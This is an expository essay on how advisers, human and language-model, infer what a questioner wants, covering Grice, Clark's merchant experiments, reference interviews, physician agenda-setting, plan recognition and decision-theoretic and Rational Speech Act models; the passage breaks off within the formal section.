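# How well language models infer what a questioner wants, especially when giving advice

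## What does it mean to infer what a questioner wants?

Pragmatics is the study of how people use sentences to convey more than their literal meaning. Much of it concerns how a listener who hears only a few words infers what the speaker wants by considering who is speaking and why. Advisers do this constantly, because people seeking help tend to ask short questions and leave out most of what prompted them. Many people now put these questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, so it matters whether the models can infer what the questioner left out.

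Suppose that two weeks before a budget review, a government official asks an adviser, "Do other countries tax sugary drinks?" Taken literally, this is a yes-or-no question, and "yes" is a true and complete answer (Mexico and the United Kingdom both do). Almost any adviser would say more, because the official also implies that she would like to know which countries, what kind of tax and perhaps how it went, and she expects the adviser to see that. She may also need information that her question doesn't imply. If the review will decide whether her government proposes its own tax, she needs whatever helps with that choice, such as how much money these taxes raise, whether people drink less, and whether a tax could take effect within the budget year. She may have left this out because she thinks it obvious or because it hasn't occurred to her.

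The official's pragmatic intent is what she wants to achieve by asking her question, beyond its literal meaning. Her decision problem is the choice she faces, including her options and what is at stake. A good answer should help her make that choice. The adviser has to infer both her intent and her decision problem from the question, knowing little else except her job and the date.

### Grice's maxims and implicature

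The standard account of how listeners do this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that talk is a kind of joint work. People in a conversation recognise some common purpose, however loose, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle. He grouped more specific rules, the maxims, under four headings and illustrated most of the headings with practical jobs.

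- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. A cook who is mixing ingredients has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later.
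- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" matching the score of "Home Sweet Home", when "sang" would have done, breaks this maxim on purpose, and readers gather that the singing was dreadful.

Grice had doubts about his scheme at the points where giving advice is hardest. He was unsure that saying too much breaks any rule, but noted that it can mislead, since hearers may suppose that the extra information has some point. He found relevance "exceedingly difficult" to pin down, because what is relevant shifts as a conversation goes on. An adviser who answers the official with drafting notes for a tax bill, for example, gives her something that might be useful later but isn't yet. He also conceded that he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, when they also talk to influence or direct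 what others do.

Speakers can use these expectations to convey an implicature, a meaning they suggest without stating and expect the listener to work out. In Grice's best-known example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so he implicates that it is, or at least may be, open. Grice set three conditions for this kind of implicature: the listener presumes that the speaker is cooperating, the speaker's words fit that presumption only if the speaker believes the implied meaning, and the speaker thinks the listener can see this. The listener's conclusion is a reasonable guess, and the speaker can withdraw the implicature. *Paul Grice* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if the passer-by adds that he doesn't know whether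 the garage is open, the implicature disappears without contradiction.

Another of Grice's examples is close to advice. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and both know that one of them wants to visit a friend if the detour is not too long. She asks where the friend lives, and her companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is an adequate answer to the question as worded, but Grice calls it less informative than it should be because she needs to plan the itinerary, a purpose her question did not mention. Since her companion knows why she is asking and has no reason to hold back, she can conclude that he doesn't know the town.

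The official's case stretches Grice's theory, because he defined implicature for speakers who say that something is so, and she only asked a question. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* cite Braun, who holds that a person who answers "How do you feel?" with "How do I look?" implicates that he feels terrible. The broader sense is needed for advice, because much of what advice-seekers imply is conveyed by their questions.

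A harder problem is that the official's question has no single best explanation. She might want precedents to defend a tax, arguments to kill one, or a line for a minister's speech. Grice accepted that when several suppositions would make sense of a remark, what the speaker implicates is indefinite too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature lists this indeterminacy among the known problems of theories like his, along with overgeneration (predicting implicatures that do not arise) and the fact that speakers often have goals other than cooperating. Elder (2024), in *Pragmatic Inference*, separates what a listener could justifiably infer from an utterance, what the speaker intended, and what the listener actually infers, and warns that these seldom match exactly. So an adviser can infer too little, as with the bare "yes", or over-read, attributing to the questioner an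 aim, attitude or constraint that the context does not support. For example, an adviser would over-read the official by assuming that she favours the tax and writing her a case for it.

### Requests that look like questions

An indirect request is a request in the form of a question or statement, such as "Can you pass the salt?" In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark described such utterances as having a chain of meanings, each depending on the one before. "This soup needs salt" is an assertion about the soup and, through that assertion, a request for the salt. In a longer chain, a parent who asks "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" uses the question to assert that the child forgot, the assertion to express a wish for the room to be clean, and the wish to tell the child to clean it.

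Clark drew from this the rule that a cooperative listener must respond to at least the last meaning in the chain. "It's six" is an adequate reply to "Can you tell me what time it is?", since telling the time also shows that the listener can, but "Yes, I can" is not. Clark reports that when another researcher, Munro, asked 61 students in Los Angeles this sort of question, 31 answered the literal question as well as giving the time, which Clark attributes partly to politeness. By the same rule, "yes" is an inadequate reply to the official if she was asking for more than a yes, while "Mexico and the United Kingdom do, and here is how" answers both her question and her request.

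The difficulty lies in that "if". Listeners understand the question about the salt largely through convention, because English speakers routinely request things by asking whether someone is able to do them. No such convention links a question about foreign countries to a request for help with a budget, so a listener has to rely mostly on the official's goals and plans. A sentence's content does not determine what a speaker is using it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a forecast or an order. Clark thought that speakers choose their utterances as steps in a plan, and that listeners understand them partly by recognising the plan. He also complained that explanations of indirect requests had so far made very little use of goals and plans.

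### What both sides take for granted

Questions also carry assumptions. A presupposition is something a speaker marks as already settled. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, and so do the denial of that sentence and the question whether China has stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) describes this survival in denials and questions as the hallmark of presupposition. An adviser who overlooks a false presupposition can mislead the questioner. Suppose the official had asked whether a neighbouring country had stopped taxing sugary drinks, when it had never taxed them. A plain "no" would be accurate in a way, but it would leave her believing that the tax is still in force. The helpful reply would tell her that the country never had such a tax.

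In her actual question she takes less for granted, but by saying "other" she still assumes that the adviser knows which country she works for. That is part of their common ground, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as everything that the members of a group take themselves to know, believe, perceive or assume in common. Knowing the same thing is not enough to make it common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails two men separately to say she will be in town tomorrow. Both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one message to both, her visit becomes common ground. Likewise, the official can rely on the adviser to think of the budget review only if she believes that he knows about it and that he knows she does too.

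On the strictest definition, two people mutually believe something when both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without limit. Just four such levels require 30 separate beliefs for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and more than 11,000 for ten, so this definition cannot realistically describe what anyone has in mind. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that people need only a shared basis, which is a fact that is evident to all of them and also shows each of them that it is evident to the others. An example is a budget timetable sent to both the official and the adviser in one message.

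Common ground can come from shared experiences or from belonging to the same community, such as a profession. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that chatbots have little of either, because they have no biography to share and the only community they have in common with an English-speaking user is that of English speakers. The claim about community seems too strong, since a model that has learned from the writings of economists can use their vocabulary with an economist. But it usually lacks evidence about who is asking. A colleague would already know that the official works on the budget, while a model has that information only if it is in the model's input.

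### What makes it advice

Answering a factual question well requires knowing the facts, but advising someone on a choice also requires knowing their situation. The adviser usually knows more about the subject, while an official seeking advice knows more about her situation, such as what her minister will accept, which proposals failed last year, and who has to sign. She may also not know what to ask. If she has never heard that taxing products more when they contain more sugar may lead manufacturers to change their recipes to pay less, she cannot ask how to design a tax that has this effect.

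Philosophers disagree about what advising is, and the disagreement affects how much an adviser has to infer. *Philosophical Advice* (2021) treats it as a communicative act that aims to get the other person to accept what the adviser recommends. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, describes it as "collaborative deliberation", in which the adviser joins in the other person's practical thinking without changing her question or making up her mind for her. On this view, peers and even people who know less can advise. *The Ethics of Advice* (2019) similarly argues that people can seek advice without thinking the adviser is better placed to know what they ought to do. No experiment will settle these conceptual arguments. Still, Habgood-Coote's account fits the official better, because she has not asked anyone to tell her whether to tax. But the question to leave unchanged is presumably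 the practical one she is considering, not the exact wording she used, so the adviser still has to find out what it is.

Grice observed that people often give information, as they give money, without knowing what the other person will use it for. The speaker should presumably include further detail if it would let the hearer answer many of her likely next questions herself. This helps when an adviser cannot be sure what the questioner wants. For example, a sentence on how much the existing taxes raise is useful to the official whether she means to defend a tax or oppose it.

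### How a language model comes to the question

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each word, or fragment of a word, from those before it. It learns grammar and facts this way, and the text also includes many conversations in which people respond to what others meant. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Preference training then rewards the model for answers that people or other models rate highly. The raters are seldom the person with the problem, and may know nothing about her situation beyond the written request. When someone uses the model, it works from a prompt, which is the text it receives. In many products, another program assembles the prompt and can add instructions or stored information to the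 user's words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness.

### Four abilities

"Understanding what the user wants" covers several abilities, and a model or a person can have some without the others. Researchers mostly test them one at a time.

Grice described the ability to recognise an implied meaning. The official intends the adviser to see that she wants more than a yes, and a listener who understands her can say so. A researcher can test this ability by asking a model what a speaker meant.

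Noticing an unstated constraint is different, because the questioner may not have implied it. An unstated constraint is a limit on what the questioner can do that the request does not mention. It may be a limit of money, time, authority or physical fact. For example, the official's department may have no power to levy taxes, or the customs service may be unable to collect a new one before the following year. She may not even be thinking of these limits. Grice's conditions all concern what a speaker expects the listener to work out, so they don't help the adviser find such limits. The adviser has to know how taxes work and check the question against that knowledge.

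Acting on what one has recognised or noticed is a further step. In Clark's account, a listener first tries to understand what the speaker meant and then decides what to do about it, and can succeed at the first step but fail at the second. A language model might correctly explain, if asked, that the official is preparing for a budget review, and still answer her original question with a history of sugar taxation since the 1920s. A test of interpretation alone would miss this failure.

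Inferring what a questioner wants also involves knowing when to ask. The official's question is an underspecified request, meaning it leaves out information the adviser needs to choose a good answer. The adviser can guess what is missing or ask a clarifying question about her aim or constraints. Clark counted such questions as cooperative. Someone who is asked "When does the museum close tonight?" and cannot tell which museum the speaker means should ask which one. But people settle for understanding each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and they would soon stop consulting an adviser who answered every question with another. Asking the official whether her government is considering a tax of its own is worth the delay if her reply would change the answer she gets, but the adviser should write the half-page without asking if the same one would serve her either way.

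## How do human advisers work out what is wanted?

Librarians and physicians learn procedures for finding out what a questioner has left unsaid, while merchants and officials rely more on experience. Researchers have recorded how some of these advisers behave in practice. Comparing language models with these advisers is fairer than comparing them with an ideal one, since few people who consult a model had access to an ideal adviser.

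### Merchants on the telephone

Clark tested his account of indirect requests with five experiments. A woman telephoned 950 businesses in the San Francisco area, asked each a single everyday question, and wrote down the reply word for word. Clark chose the wording, so he could change a few words and see how the replies changed.

Most merchants answered more than the literal question. When a caller asked 30 of them "Do you close before seven tonight?", 25 gave their closing time and only four answered just yes or no. When she asked 100 liquor stores whether a bottle of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than $5 (or, in half the calls, $6), 77 gave the price.

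In the last experiment, she asked 200 restaurants about credit cards, using four wordings. She asked a further question of those that said yes to a particular card. Five cards were in use locally. The table covers only the restaurants that could truthfully say yes.

| Question | Restaurants that said which cards they took |
|---|---|
| Do you accept American Express cards? | 0 of 20 |
| Do you accept Master Charge cards? | 2 of 32 |
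| Do you accept credit cards? | 24 of 45 |
| Do you accept any kinds of credit cards? | 35 of 39 |
| Do you accept any other credit cards? (follow-up) | 48 of 50 |

Clark explained the pattern by the caller's likely plan. Someone who owns one card will ask about it by name and needs only a "yes". Someone who asks about "any kinds" probably owns several cards but not all five, so she needs a list to check hers against. The restaurateur infers which cards she probably has from the words she chose and those she could have chosen. He also considers what a bare "yes" would suggest. In reply to the two general questions, every restaurant that took only one card named it, but only 60% of those that took all five said so.

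Of the restaurants that answered no to the general questions, 38% mentioned personal cheques. The caller had not asked about cheques, but they too would let her pay for dinner without cash. A few restaurateurs corrected something she had taken for granted. One said, "Uh, yes, we accept credit cards. But tonight we are closed."

These questions are about as easy as advice gets. A restaurateur knows that the caller is probably a customer and has heard her question many times. Yet 20 of 45 answered "Do you accept credit cards?" with only a yes, and nobody can say whether they were wrong, because the caller was not a real customer with particular cards to use. Clark thought that the merchants were guessing what she wanted, and that many added a list of the cards they accepted in case she wanted it. He assigned probabilities to such guesses, as later formal models do.

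### The reference interview

Librarians often cannot tell what someone needs from one sentence, so they ask questions in a conversation they call the reference interview. The standard description is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists in specialised libraries, many of whom served engineers and scientists. He held that a need passes through four levels before it reaches the librarian.

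1. The visceral need is a lack that the person may not even be conscious of. The official is uneasy about the review.
2. The conscious need is an ill-defined area of indecision, which she could describe only in a rambling way. She suspects that someone will propose a tax on sugary drinks and that she will have nothing to say.
3. The formalized need is a clear statement of what she doesn't know, such as how much these taxes raise and whether people drink less.
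4. The compromised need is the question she actually presents, cut to fit what she thinks the library can deliver: "Do other countries tax sugary drinks?"

Before planning a search, the librarian works back from the compromised question to the formalized need, or to the conscious need if possible. Taylor listed five things to find out along the way, the first of which is the subject. One of his librarians recalled a man who wanted material on "contact terminals", a term too vague to search for. The librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones, and learned that he meant the wrapped type when he rejected both. Librarians may also pause to do a quick search, then show the person a sample and ask whether it is roughly right.

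The second thing to find out is why the person is asking, which Taylor considered probably the most important. He observed that people often cannot define what they want but can explain what they need it for. They also tend to ask very specific questions, as if ashamed to show how little they know. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to be for a company's broad proposal on commercial aviation. Another person wanted to verify that a place existed and ended up with a search on rat repellents.

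The librarian then considers who is asking, including their position in the organisation and what they already know, and how the question fits the way the library has organised its files. Finally, the librarian considers what kind of answer the person will accept. People usually arrive with an idea of this, which the conversation may change.

Taylor's account is persuasive as a description of skilled work, but it doesn't show how often the method succeeds. He wrote that there were no quantitative data on these conversations, and librarians describing their own work may remember cases like the rat repellents better than routine ones, such as a reader who wanted an address and got one. One librarian recommended "eternal suspicion" that readers don't ask for what they really want. An adviser who took this literally would constantly read too much into requests. Whether advisers should look behind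 a request at all is a separate question.

### Patients and ministers

A patient with several concerns may mention a minor one first, so physicians are supposed to collect the whole list before pursuing any item on it. This is called agenda-setting. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter*, a protocol for a review of research on the technique, defines it as working with the patient to "elicit, propose, and organize" the topics of the visit.

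Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999), in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda*, describe how physicians with advanced training in communication find out what a patient wants. They open with a question such as "What brings you in today?" and respond to the answer with "Uh-huh" or "What else?", which don't steer the patient towards any one topic. Once the patient has nothing to add, they agree with her on what to deal with first before asking the narrow questions needed for a diagnosis. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, summarises an example in which a patient with back pain turns out also to be tired and feeling down, and the physician asks her to rank the three. In another, the physician hears about the back pain and moves straight on to the patient's occupation and last physical examination.

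Even slight prompts can matter. In *Can teaching agenda-setting skills to physicians improve clinical interaction quality?*, one physician who had learned the technique said that a very important part of a patient's problem came out "only after the third 'uh-huh'". Some others on the course said that the technique kept them from finishing visits on time.

Officials also often receive a minister's request for advice (a commission, in British usage) through someone else, which makes it harder to tell what the minister wants. Taylor's librarians had the same problem when a vice president for research sent a competent researcher to the library as a messenger, because the messenger often had no idea what the request was for. The librarian had to make an educated guess from knowledge of the organisation, or find a way to consult the vice president without embarrassing the messenger.

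Officials can make a similar guess from what they know of the minister. In *The civil servant's view*, a Policy Unstuck interview, the former British deputy director Andy Ormerod-Cloke says that some ministers want the details, some mainly carry out the Secretary of State's agenda and will accept trade-offs, and others care mostly about communications and winning political arguments. He suggests looking at how a minister answers questions in parliament, since one who advocates a lot but gives few specifics is probably the last kind. He also advises outside organisations to ask whether the government is still open to ideas or only needs help making a settled policy work. An official asked for advice on sugary drinks could usefully ask the same, because a minister needs to know how a tax compares with the alternatives before choosing it, and needs help designing and defending it afterwards.

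This is one man's experience, told to promote a training course for people who want to influence government. His method is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how often officials correctly work out what their ministers want.

### What limited resources tell an adviser

Limits on a questioner's money, time and authority rule out some answers and help an adviser infer what kind of answer the questioner wants.

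Ormerod-Cloke gives an example of the first from work on private renting in England in 2013. The government had no budget for publicity or for changing the law, so it could not have used a proposal for new legislation, however strong the case. The organisations that had influence offered data, suggested changes to a planned guide for tenants, and promised to distribute the guide through their own channels.

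A stated budget also changes which part of a question matters. In another of Clark's experiments, the caller asked 100 liquor merchants whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. She first told half of them that she wanted to buy some bourbon, and the other half that she had $5 to spend. About two-thirds of each group told her the price. But 33 of the 50 who had heard about the $5 explicitly answered yes or no, compared with 24 of the other 50. That answer tells a caller with $5 whether she can buy the bottle. The difference, which came from changing one short sentence, is modest and only just statistically significant.

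Advisers can also infer what a questioner wants from the limits on the conversation itself: how long she will wait, how much she will read and how much trouble she took over asking. One of Taylor's librarians said that needing an answer in 30 minutes largely settles both the form of the answer and which questions the librarian can ask. There is no time for a literature search or a long interview. A minister's office that wants half a page by four o'clock probably wants a line to take or a few figures for a meeting, while someone who allows three weeks and ten pages presumably wants the options compared.

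The effort a person puts into asking is harder to interpret. Clark's restaurateurs could learn from it because every caller had the same reason to be efficient, so one who said "any kinds of credit cards" instead of "credit cards" probably added the words for a reason. A short question to an adviser may mean that a short answer will do, but it may also come from embarrassment, as Taylor noticed, or from a belief that the rest is obvious. An adviser should therefore give more weight to an explicit deadline or page limit than to the shortness of the question.

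An adviser can use one fact both to rule out suggestions and to infer what someone wants. The official's budget review is in two weeks, which is too soon to commission a study of what a tax would do in her own country, so the adviser can drop that suggestion. The deadline also makes it likely that she wants something she can use at the review.

### How often physicians hear the whole agenda

Medicine has the best record of how advisers behave, because researchers can tape consultations and time them. Marvel and colleagues analysed 264 visits to 29 experienced family physicians, nearly all in the United States. The physicians asked an open question about the patient's concerns in 75% of the visits, but patients finished listing their concerns in only 28%. Physicians who redirected the conversation did so after 23 seconds on average, usually when the patient had mentioned one concern. Twelve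 years earlier, Beckman and Frankel had studied mostly trainee physicians and found an average of 18 seconds and a completion rate of 23%.

Letting patients finish would have taken little extra time. Patients who raised at least one concern and were allowed to complete their list took an average of 32 seconds, and visits in which patients finished were not significantly longer than the others. When physicians never asked about concerns, 35% of patients brought up something new after the physician had finished taking the history, compared with 15% when physicians did ask.

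Years in practice made no difference to whether patients finished. Physicians who had completed fellowships in communication and family counselling let them finish in 44% of visits, twice the rate of their colleagues, but people who choose such training may already have been better listeners. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since a physician who said "Tell me more about the leg pain" and later returned to "Anything else?" counted as having redirected the patient.

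A later set of 112 recorded consultations looks worse. Clinicians elicited the agenda in 40 of them (36%), including about half of the primary care visits and a fifth of the visits to specialists, who may have assumed they knew enough from the referral. They interrupted 27 of those 40 patients, after a median of 11 seconds. Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, objected that uninterrupted patients needed a median of only 6 seconds, so at least half of the interrupted ones should already have stated their concern. But the two groups are not comparable, because many of the patients who finished quickly had said only that they had no concerns, which gave the physician little chance to interrupt. Phillips, Singh Ospina and Montori (2019), replying under the same title, accepted that many visits are too short for everything they are meant to cover, whether or not the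 clinician interrupts.

A physician who interrupts may still have guessed correctly from the patient's first sentence. Dyche and Swiderski (2005) measured understanding more directly, and found that physicians' understanding of the main reasons for the visit was 24% lower when they failed to ask for the patient's agenda.

### Why neither side notices

Misreadings do more harm when questioners don't catch them, and experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The University of Chicago's account of the work, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that listeners in 40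 pairs misunderstood 39% of the sentences, even though the speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

Speakers believed that 46% of the misunderstood sentences had been understood, but they made the opposite mistake with only 12% of the sentences that listeners understood. Together with the overall error rate of 39%, these figures imply that speakers expected to be understood about 72% of the time and were understood 61% of the time. (Schonwlad describes the 46% as a share of the sentences that speakers thought had been understood, but that would mean listeners did better on the sentences speakers had doubts about.)

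Listeners were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This matters for advice because neither the questioner nor the adviser has a reason to clarify a request they think was understood. The error rate doesn't apply to real requests, since the researchers picked ambiguous sentences and gave listeners little other information.

A third person can sometimes judge better than the speaker whether a message was understood. People who knew the intended meaning and only overheard the exchange did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it. But knowing the intention can mislead onlookers too. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes earlier experiments by Keysar in which participants read about a conversation that ended in an ambiguous remark. Those whose private information made the remark look sarcastic were more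 likely to expect the person addressed to hear it as sarcastic, even though that person lacked the information.

People can overestimate how much has been understood even when they share no language. In *The extreme illusion of understanding*, Mandarin speakers overestimated how much Americans had understood of what they said in Chinese, even after learning that the Americans knew no Chinese. The Americans overestimated it too. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, because Spanish is closer to Italian and this made them more confident. An adviser who partly knows a questioner's field may also overestimate their own understanding, though neither study tested this.

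Even professionals who share a vocabulary can misunderstand each other. For 60% of the patients that hospital interns handed over at the end of a shift, the incoming intern did not recognise what the departing intern considered most important. The interns nevertheless thought the handovers had gone well.

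## Can the inference be written as a calculation?

Clark's merchants used a caller's wording to guess what she wanted. Two groups of researchers have tried to describe this kind of guess precisely enough for a computer to make it. In the late 1970s, computer scientists treated a question as a step in the questioner's plan and wrote rules for inferring the rest of it. Linguists and psychologists later treated a question as evidence about a decision the questioner faced, and used probabilities to work out which answer would help most.

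### The station clerk

The computer scientist James Allen studied conversations at an information booth in a Toronto railway station. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) gives a typical example. A traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk replies, "3:15 at gate 7." The traveller had not asked about the gate, but the clerk presumably inferred that the traveller wanted to board the train and would need to know where to find it. Allen called this obstacle detection.

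Allen and Raymond Perrault published their theory of such exchanges in 1980, and Allen wrote a program that simulates the clerk. It works with actions, each of which has preconditions (what must be true first), a body (the steps it consists of) and effects. In a companion paper, Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, give rules for inferring a plan. In slightly simplified notation, the rules have this form:

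B(h, W(s, X)) ⇒ B(h, W(s, Y))

Here s is the speaker and h is the hearer. W(s, X) means s wants X, and B(h, P) means h believes P. The arrow means that the first belief makes the second plausible but doesn't prove it. The rule applies if Y is an effect of action X, if X is a precondition of action Y, or if X is part of the body of Y.

In the Montreal example, the traveller wants to know the departure time. Knowing the time is a precondition of catching the train, so the traveller plausibly wants to catch it. The clerk then reasons back from catching the train to its other preconditions, finds that the traveller must also know the gate, and mentions it.

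Many rules can apply at once, so the program rates the candidate plans. It lowers a plan's rating if the plan depends on something false, needs someone to do what they can't, or would bring about something that is already true. It also works backwards from the goals that people at a station usually have. Perrault, Allen and Cohen write in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* that a clerk who expects people to be boarding or meeting trains can make sense of a fragment like "The 3:15 train to Windsor?"

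The same paper has an example closer to advice. Someone asks where the nearest service station is, and the other person knows that it is closed. "Two blocks east" would be true but misleading, and "It's closed" is the helpful reply. The questioner never mentioned opening hours, but the plan to use the service station depends on them. With plan recognition, an adviser can find an unstated constraint like this by inferring the plan, listing its preconditions and checking each one. Grice's conditions gave no way to do this. If the official plans to propose a tax on sugary drinks, one precondition is that somebody can collect it. An adviser who knows that the customs service can't collect it until the following year should tell her.

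The questioner may not have meant the adviser to go this far, and the theory allows for that. Perrault and Allen describe two ways a hearer might answer "Can you tell me the secret?" by telling it. The hearer may take the question literally, work out what the speaker wants, and decide to help. Or the hearer may recognise that the speaker intended this inference, in which case the speaker has made an indirect request.

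Later researchers in this tradition treated wasted effort as evidence of what a speaker wants. Suppose a speaker's words fit a plan P that achieves some goal, but another plan P′ would have achieved it with less effort, so that effort(P′) < effort(P). A rational speaker must have had another reason for choosing P. Perhaps P also serves a further goal, or P′ would have led to something the speaker wants to avoid. The official could have found out whether other countries tax sugary drinks with a minute's web search. If asking an adviser took her more effort, she probably wants something that the search wouldn't have given her. This inference can fail because the adviser has to estimate how much effort each option takes the official, and she may simply find it easier to ask.

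The clerk's program depended on there being few possible plans at the station. Blaylock writes that larger domains have too many possible plans for the approach to work, and that the program handled only one utterance at a time. Researchers usually wrote the library of plans by hand, and most had tested their systems with fewer than a hundred goals. One later system handled up to 500,000 goals, though many were combinations of simpler ones.

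The theory also leaves out how much an answer would help with each plan. The ratings show only which plan is most likely, but an adviser sometimes needs to prepare for a less likely one because a poor answer would do more harm if that were the real plan.

### Weighing two purposes

The linguist Robert van Rooij proposed in 2003 that a good answer is one that helps to resolve the questioner's decision problem. How complete it should be then depends on its usefulness in the context, as *The pragmatics of exhaustivity in embedded questions* puts the theory. Formally, a decision problem D has four parts:

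- W, the states the world might be in;
- A, the actions open to the questioner;
- U(w, a), how good action a would be for her in state w;
- π(w), how probable she thinks state w is.

A response r changes her beliefs from π(w) to π(w | r), and she then chooses the action that looks best. The value of the response is what she can expect from that action:

V(D, r) = max over a of Σ_w π(w | r) · U(w, a)

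The symbol Σ_w means "add up over all states w". The questioner never expects to do worse with extra true information, because she can ignore it. The formula therefore always favours saying more, unless we subtract something for the time it takes to say and read.

An adviser who doesn't know which decision problem lies behind a question q needs two further steps. The first is Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each problem was beforehand, P(D), with how likely someone facing it would be to ask this question, P(q | D):

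P(D | q) = P(q | D) · P(D) ÷ Σ_D′ P(q | D′) · P(D′)

The sum runs over every decision problem D′ under consideration, and P(D | q) is the posterior, the probability of D once the question has been asked. The adviser then chooses the response with the highest expected value:

EV(r) = Σ_D P(D | q) · V(D, r)

Suppose the official asks "Do other countries tax sugary drinks?" because she has one of two problems. In D1 she is deciding whether to propose a tax, and in D2 she is preparing a factual reply, perhaps to a letter. The probability that she asks this question is 0.2 under D1 and 0.6 under D2, because if she were deciding, she would more often ask about revenue or timing. The adviser can send a bare list of countries, or a list that adds how much each tax raised and how long it took to introduce. All these numbers are invented, and the values allow for reading time, so the longer list is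 worth less than the bare one under D2.

| Answer | Value in D1 (deciding) | Value in D2 (factual reply) | Expected value if D1 and D2 were equally likely beforehand | Expected value if D1 had a prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| List with revenue and lead times | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With equal priors, the posterior for D1 is (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25. The bare list is then worth 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.80, and the fuller one 0.75. If the adviser remembers that the budget review is two weeks away and raises the prior for D1 to 0.8, the posterior becomes 0.16 ÷ 0.28 = 0.57. The fuller list is then worth 0.81 and the bare one 0.54. The change in the prior alone reverses the choice, since her words and the value of each answer under each hypothesis stay the same.

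The fuller list becomes the better choice once the posterior for D1 passes 0.3, which requires a prior of about 0.56. The adviser should then send it even if the questioner more likely needs a factual reply, because sending the bare list to someone who is deciding loses 0.7, while sending the fuller list to someone who needs a factual reply loses 0.3.

### Where the chance of a question comes from

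The result in that example depended largely on the figures 0.2 and 0.6, which an adviser needs some way to arrive at. The Rational Speech Act framework derives such figures from the assumption that people choose their words sensibly. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets it out in three layers. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every option and then scales the results to add up to 1.

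- A literal listener L₀ hears an utterance u and rules out every state in which it is false: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) · ⟦u⟧(w). Here P(w) is the prior probability of state w, and ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if not.
- A speaker S₁ who knows the state prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(w | u) − C(u)]). C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. The higher the number α, the more strictly the speaker sticks to the best option.
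- A pragmatic listener L₁ works back from the utterance to the state that would have led the speaker to choose it: L₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) · S₁(u | w).

Suppose a speaker can use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The word "blue" fits two of these shapes, so the literal listener gives each a probability of one half. A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that shape, and with α = 1 and equal costs would say "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square could say "blue" or "square", which each fit two shapes, and would say "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of 60% and the circle 40%.

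This is an implicature expressed in numbers, and other evidence can override it, as it can Grice's implicatures. If the listener had reason beforehand to think the circle twice as likely as the blue square, the circle would be the more likely meaning, at 57%.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which match Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. No factor matches his maxim of Relation. In this basic version, the speaker wants the listener to know the state of the world, whether or not the listener has any use for it.

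PRIOR-PQ, a model of how people answer yes-or-no questions, adds relevance by giving the questioner a decision problem. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, published it, and Linglib, a library of formalised linguistic models on Hawkins's website, restates it in formal definitions. It begins with a simple answerer R₀, who picks at random from the true responses that the model allows for a question. The questioner expects such an answerer and chooses the question that will help most with her problem:

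Q(q | D) ∝ exp(α · E[V(D, r) − k · C(r)])

E stands for the average over the states the world might be in and the responses R₀ might give, C(r) is the cost of a response, and k is the weight on that cost. The pragmatic answerer uses Q(q | D) as the chance of the question in Bayes' rule, and then gives each possible response a score:

score(r) = (1 − β) · log L₀(w | r) + β · Σ_D P(D | q) · V(D, r) − k · C(r)

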